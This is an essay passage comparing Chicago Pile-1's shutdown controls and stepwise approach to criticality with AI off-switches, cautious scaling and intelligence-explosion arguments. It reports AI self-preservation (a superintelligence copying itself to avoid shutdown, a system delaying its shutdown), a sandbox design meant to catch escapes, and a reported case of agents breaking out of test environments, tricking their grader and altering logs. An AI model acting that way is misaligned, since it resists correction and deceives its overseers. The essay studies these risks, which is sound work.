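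Another difference is that an AI model is a set of files that can be copied, whereas the pile was several hundred tons of graphite and uranium in a squash court. An off-switch like the pile's works on an AI only while people know where every copy is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the book that *If Anyone Builds It* accompanies. According to a review in The Spectator, they argue that a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere, so that people could no longer shut it down. The reviewer fairly objects that if a machine still had to trick or bribe people, they could still switch it off.

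People may also be reluctant to use an off-switch. Shutting down the pile deprived nobody of anything useful, since it produced only half a watt. Conitzer notes that designs that leave the decision to people rely on them to judge correctly when to shut a system down, and then to do it even if they are tempted to go on enjoying its benefits. If a hospital or a power grid had come to depend on the system, switching it off could itself be dangerous, as shutting down the reactor was at Chernobyl.

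### Stopping one system or stopping development

The Zip rod could stop one pile but not the Manhattan Project, let alone the German programme that the physicists believed they were racing. Ten days after the first run, the team ran the pile again, at 200 watts.

Laws about AI off-switches mostly concern single systems too. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the European Union's AI Act requires ways to deactivate AI systems safely, but they call the practical effectiveness of such measures debatable. They also explain that developers find it hard to stop by themselves because companies and countries are competing for an advantage so large that none can risk slowing down alone.

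In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" on this larger scale, for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop dangerous AI development when it decided to. This would include tracking the specialised chips that train advanced models, securing the models against theft, and having emergency plans ready. They distinguish it from a Halt, an actual worldwide moratorium that might last for decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI before anyone knows how to control it. They favour an eventual Halt, but think that even people who don't should want the ability to call one.

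The best part of the argument from the pile is that people should build the means of stopping before they need them. The engineering carries over less well. The SCRAM line was fail-safe, so a cut wire stopped the reaction, but AI development would continue if an international agreement broke down or an inspectorate lost its funding. A fail-safe version would have to stop development when oversight failed, perhaps through licences for large training runs that expired unless regulators renewed them. Barnett and Scher also stress how visible the work is at present, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips. If that changed, an Off Switch based on tracking chips could no longer detect the work.

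### A shutdown safety valve

Conitzer's own proposal tries to address self-preservation in a single system. Developers would give the AI the primary goal of being shut down, rather than guarding an off-switch against it. If it couldn't achieve that, its secondary goal would be to do useful work. Other researchers, including Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, had already explored the idea of an AI that seeks its own shutdown.

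The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. The outer one would be as strong as possible, and the inner one would be deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying level of ability could break out of it. Between the two would be a simple, reliable shutdown button. For example, the developers could set up a public website and have the inner sandbox open after a single visit to it. A system that gained free access to the internet could then reach the button immediately, while a weaker system would stay inside and do its work. The name comes from the valve on a boiler, which opens when the pressure gets too high, as the inner sandbox would when the system's ability gets too high.

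Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the valve to be reliable. The argument treats a system's abilities as a list of scores. For every dangerous list c there must be a lower list a that is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and the developers must at some point test a system b that falls in between:

$$\vec{a} < \vec{b} < \vec{c}$$

The developers must finish evaluating b before they try anything stronger. That system must go straight to the button and press it, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. If all this holds, nobody ever creates a system with the dangerous abilities c.

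Conitzer rightly calls these assumptions rather strong. Developers have to anticipate every dangerous ability, and abilities must not jump from harmless to dangerous between tests. Training also has to instil the goal properly, and its failure to do so is a large part of the problem that off-switches are supposed to guard against. A system might delay its shutdown to finish its other work, or launch further AI systems to make sure it stayed off. Conitzer offers the valve as one tool among others and warns against false confidence in it.

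The design partly resembles the first safety rod in Chicago, whose catch tended to open unless a current held it shut. Conitzer wants an AI system's goals to have the same tendency. If anyone could build such a system, this would be a much better safeguard than a switch that the system has reason to disable.

Even then, the developers would have to decide what to do after a shutdown. They might study it and learn how to continue safely. Or they might strengthen the inner sandbox a little and try again, repeating this until the valve no longer opened when it should. Fermi's team also reset its equipment and carried on after the rod fell before lunch, but it knew exactly why the rod had fallen.

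## Approaching a threshold in steps, and the case for scaling AI cautiously

Fermi's team could explain the rod that fell before lunch because it had been measuring the pile for weeks. The physicists had also practiced on thirty smaller experimental piles, all below the critical size, before they finished the one under the stands, according to Allardice and Trapnell. A developer who wants to keep building more powerful AI, but carefully, could follow their example by scaling up in small steps, measuring after each one, predicting the next, and stopping if something looks wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been writing about the pile since 2008, draws nearly the opposite lesson from it.

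### Forecasting the critical layer

Each layer of bricks was about four inches thick. As the pile rose, the builders frequently read a neutron counter, and every night they left a piece of indium foil as near the centre as they could. Indium becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, so they could measure the foil's radioactivity the next morning to find how intense the neutrons had been. According to Fermi, the team took these measurements to avoid reaching the critical size by accident and to know what that size was before the pile reached it.

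The builders needed no outside source of neutrons, because uranium emits a few by itself. In a pile below critical, each of these starts a chain that eventually dies out. Counting the first neutron and all its descendants, the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

which is 10 if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. As k approaches 1 the count heads for infinity, which makes it awkward to extrapolate. Its inverse heads for zero, and anyone with a ruler can see roughly where it will arrive.

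Even in a lattice with a k of exactly 1 at infinite size, the neutron intensity at the centre would grow with the square of the pile's radius, R. Fermi adjusted for this by dividing R² by A, the foil's count per minute. The ratio would stay constant for such a lattice, but for one with a higher k it falls to zero at the critical size. In the pile it was 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54, a drop of about 5.2 per layer. At that rate it would reach zero after another 1.8 layers, just short of layer 56.

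The same calculation with earlier pairs of measurements shows how the forecast improved.

| Layers measured | R²/A | Layer at which a straight line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and 23 | 320 and 294 | 68 |
| 33 and 36 | 178 and 149 | 51 |
| 41 and 45 | 98 and 70 | 55 |
| 47 and 51 | 52 and 25 | 55 |
| 51 and 54 | 25 and 9.5 | 56 |

The first forecast in the table is twelve layers too high and would have been dangerous to rely on. The later forecasts are right or a little low, and the low ones would have made the builders cautious too soon. Fermi drew a curve through all the points instead of a line through two.

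The raw counts would have been a much worse guide. They rose from 4,400 a minute at layer 51 to 12,400 at layer 54, and someone who extended that trend would have expected about 35,000 at layer 57. Fermi recorded layer 57 as "divergent", meaning that the count would not settle at any level with the cadmium out. The data could have been used to predict this, but only someone who knew the theory would have known to plot R²/A.

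Stopping early mattered a good deal because the full sphere the builders had planned would have had a k of about 1.009 with the cadmium out, which is past prompt critical. This estimate is rough because it assumes the missing layers would have been as good as the rest.

### The last rod

On the afternoon of 1 December, measurements showed that the pile was almost large enough to become critical. Anderson's crew added the last layer, and he and Zinn took more readings. Both were certain that the pile would become critical if they pulled the rods out. They had agreed not to start it without Fermi and the rest of the group, so they locked the rods and left it until morning.

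At 10:37 the next day, Fermi told Weil to pull the last rod to the 13-foot mark. He pointed to a spot on the chart and said the trace would level off there, and a few minutes later it did. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six inches, then twice more before half past eleven. Allardice and Trapnell write that Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the instruments. Fermi then had the automatic control rod pushed in as a check, and the count fell.

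The formula for dying chains makes such predictions possible. Halving the distance between k and 1 doubles the level at which the neutron count settles. Once operators have learned from the first few steps how much each inch of rod changes k, they can calculate the next level.

After lunch, at 2:50, the team pulled the control rod out another foot. The pen ran off the paper, and they had to change the scale. At 3:20 they pulled the rod out six more inches, and the trace levelled off again. At 3:25 Fermi asked for one more foot and told Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing.

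Checking that prediction took some care because the count takes a long time to settle when the pile is just below critical, so a slow rise that will level off looks at first much like one that will continue. Fermi therefore calculated the rate of growth over a minute, then repeated the calculation about a minute later and again three minutes after that. The rate would have been falling if the pile had been below critical. It stayed the same, and he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

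Building the pile in a city was arguably a gamble, but pulling out the last foot of control rod was much less of one, because a series of Fermi's predictions had already proved correct and the pile was too small to become prompt critical. A reader's letter in The Washington Times in November 2025, however, presents the experiment as a gamble that went ahead despite fears of a catastrophe.

Raising the power was separate from raising k. The team stopped the first run at half a watt and went to 200 watts ten days later, a 400-fold increase, without adding any bricks. The operators let the intensity climb to the level they wanted, then pushed the rod back to about the critical position, where the intensity levelled off. They kept it steady by moving the rod a centimetre or two now and then. The radiation limit was the only thing that kept them from going higher.

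### Louis Slotin's screwdriver

A gradual approach can still kill a physicist who understands the reaction. On 21 May 1946, at Los Alamos, Louis Slotin, who had worked at the Chicago laboratory during the war, was showing colleagues how to bring the plutonium core of a bomb close to critical. He was lowering a half-shell of beryllium, which reflects neutrons, over the core, using a screwdriver blade to keep the gap open while a counter clicked. The screwdriver slipped, the shell dropped, and the core became prompt critical for a fraction of a second. Slotin pulled the shell off and died nine days later. Alvin Graves, one of the three men who had stood above the Chicago pile with the cadmium solution, was right behind him and fell seriously ill but survived.

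Slotin knew the theory, used a counter and worked in small steps, but nothing limited the size of a step taken by mistake, so a slip of his hand could close the whole gap at once. Weil, by contrast, could not have made the pile prompt critical even by pulling his rod all the way out.

The assembly had no automatic shutdown, and a falling rod like Chicago's would have been far too slow to help. A rig that raised the lower half from below would have been safer, because gravity would have widened the gap if it slipped. Los Alamos moved this kind of work to remote control after the accident. Anyone who proposes to scale AI in steps should likewise ask how large a step could happen by accident.

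### The threshold argument

Yudkowsky introduced the pile into a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would change the world abruptly. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses it as an example of a repeating process that produces a sudden change. Each generation of neutrons does the same thing as the one before, yet the reaction dies down if k is 0.9994 and grows if k is 1.0006. Yudkowsky argues that if Fermi had assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56, students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger.

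The AI counterpart is a system that improves its own design, then uses the improvement to find the next one. The statistician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect one to start in 2027. Improvements multiply if each one leads on average to more than one further improvement of the same size, and die out if it leads to less than one.

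*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* calls the analogy inexact and explains one reason. Neutrons repeat themselves, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, goes further and disclaims any argument by analogy. There the pile is only a simple process to start from, and it helps to sort opinions into three groups:

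- With k below 1, each gain in ability costs so much more than the last that self-improvement soon stalls.
- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the world economy to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- With prompt k well above 1, an AI rewrites its own software or takes over more computers, and it can go round the loop again without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

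The last case uses the physics well. A chip factory takes years to build, so needing one for every round of improvement would slow an AI much as delayed neutrons slowed the pile, while an AI that could improve through software alone would have no such delay. Yudkowsky's figure for the pile is less reliable. The paper gives a doubling time of a tenth of a second if all the neutrons had been prompt and k had been 1.0006, but the usual generation time for graphite gives 1.2 seconds, which would still have been too fast for Weil to control.

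By 2021 the question had become how much warning there would be. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and that the world would already look very different by then. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, Yudkowsky accepts the first claim but answers that it may not help, since the almost critical pile came just "one hour earlier" than the critical one.

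That is true of the final step but misleading about the steps leading up to it. The foil count had risen ninefold between layers 45 and 54, and the builders had known for days roughly where the threshold was. A nearly critical pile gave plenty of warning to people who could read the signs. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI close to a threshold would give a signal that its developers could read, and whether they would have enough time to act on it before the AI crossed the threshold.

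*If Anyone Builds It* takes up the first of these in an imaginary dialogue. Simplicio wants to keep stacking mysterious warm bricks because scientists can't agree on where the danger begins. Salviati replies that their disagreement is a reason to worry more, because it shows that nobody understands the bricks. This is a convincing reply to complacency, but it doesn't show that AI has such a threshold. The bricks in the dialogue are uranium, so the threshold is built in from the start.

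### What the critics said

Tyrrell, an early commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, objected that Hanson could accept the whole story about Fermi without giving up anything. Fermi had made a precise prediction from a precise model. Tyrrell thought that in the debate Hanson was the one with a model, which gave a low probability, while Yudkowsky was more like a bystander warning Fermi that something unforeseen might happen between layers 32 and 33. Another commenter replied that Hanson's model was nothing like Fermi's, since it was a rough line through a few historical events, but conceded that Yudkowsky had no numbers either. Both had a point. The pile shows that a sharp threshold is possible, but not how likely one is in AI.

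A commenter later objected that a pile has two separate variables, while the simplest models of self-improving AI have only one. In a pile, the bricks and rods set k, and k determines how fast the neutron count grows or shrinks. At low power, adding neutrons does not change k. In the AI models, the single variable is intelligence, which determines its own rate of growth. The commenter suggested fire as a better comparison, because a fire needs enough heat to keep producing heat.

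This matters more for cautious scaling than it might seem. Suppose that the growth rate of some measure of ability, I, depends on I itself:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{p}$$

If p is 1, growth is exponential, like the pile's. If p is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all later doublings fit into the next three months. No real process could follow that curve to the end. But Fermi could check that the pile's growth rate was constant and then let the reaction run for a while, and a developer on even the early part of this curve could not, because the growth rate would keep rising.

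A one-variable model is too simple for current AI, though, because research also needs chips, electricity, data, time for experiments and people to approve the budget. Developers and governments control many of these, much as Weil controlled the rod. The model would describe self-improvement well only if self-improvement depended much less on these inputs.

### Scaling AI in steps today

The case for copying Fermi in AI development holds only if the steps are small, some measurement shows when the threshold is near, developers can predict what each step will do, and they are willing to stop.

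It is hard to tell whether the steps in scaling AI are small, because the most obvious measure, the number of operations used in training, is a poor one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But better algorithms can get more ability out of the same number of operations, much as purer graphite could bring a pile closer to a self-sustaining chain reaction with the same number of bricks.

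The large developers rely on capability thresholds for measurement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that lists dangerous abilities, such as serious help with biological weapons, and commits the company to stronger safeguards if a model shows them in tests. These tests resemble the limit on the pile's safety circuit more than Fermi's foils. They can detect that a model has crossed a threshold, but only once the model exists, and they are much less useful for estimating how far the next model is from one.

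The closest thing to a measurement of k comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running list of AI milestones, summarises METR's November 2026 assessment as finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff estimated that one internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. These figures measure different things, and neither has a known value at which progress would start to sustain itself. Like the raw neutron counts, they are clearly rising but hard to extrapolate without a theory.

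Anthropic has at least done something comparable to leaving the cadmium in while stacking bricks. According to the same list, the company "deliberately limited" the skills that most directly speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, when it trained Mythos 5.2, holding them at about the level of an earlier model, Opus 5.5. How well this works depends on whether those skills can be separated from general ability in programming and mathematics, which the company is not trying to limit.

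AI systems can also interfere with the instruments used to monitor them. Fermi had to worry about a faulty counter, but not about the pile tampering with it. *We have started losing control of AI* (Lovely, 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments after being given an impossible test. They worked together to trick the program that graded them and altered their activity logs to hide it.

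AI developers come closest to Fermi in their ability to predict, but only for one quantity, a model's training loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next piece of text. They predict a large model's loss using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs. These predictions can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But developers can't tell from a model's loss whether it can find security holes in a bank's software, which is the kind of thing people need to know before training it.

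Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that researchers know too little about the algorithms behind thinking to give "Fermi-style verdicts" on exactly when an AI's abilities will start to climb without levelling off. Yudkowsky hopes at most to answer coarser questions, such as whether self-improving AI can go critical at all. An answer would be useful, but it would not tell a developer which step to stop at.

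The willingness to stop may be the hardest part of the Chicago Pile-1 approach to copy. Zinn and Anderson could lock the rods on 1 December because waiting for Fermi delayed them by only one night. The wider wartime programme was less willing to wait. Allardice and Trapnell report that the Manhattan Project was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont for a $350 million plant based on a pile that nobody had yet run. If the experiment had gone badly, the pressure to try again would have been enormous.

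AI companies face similar pressure from competitors, and a pause lasting months would set them back far more than a one-night delay. Lovely favours a law that would prevent the companies from making the decision themselves. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would pause frontier AI development in the United States until the government had set up a cabinet-level regulator and written safety rules. It would not bind developers in other countries.
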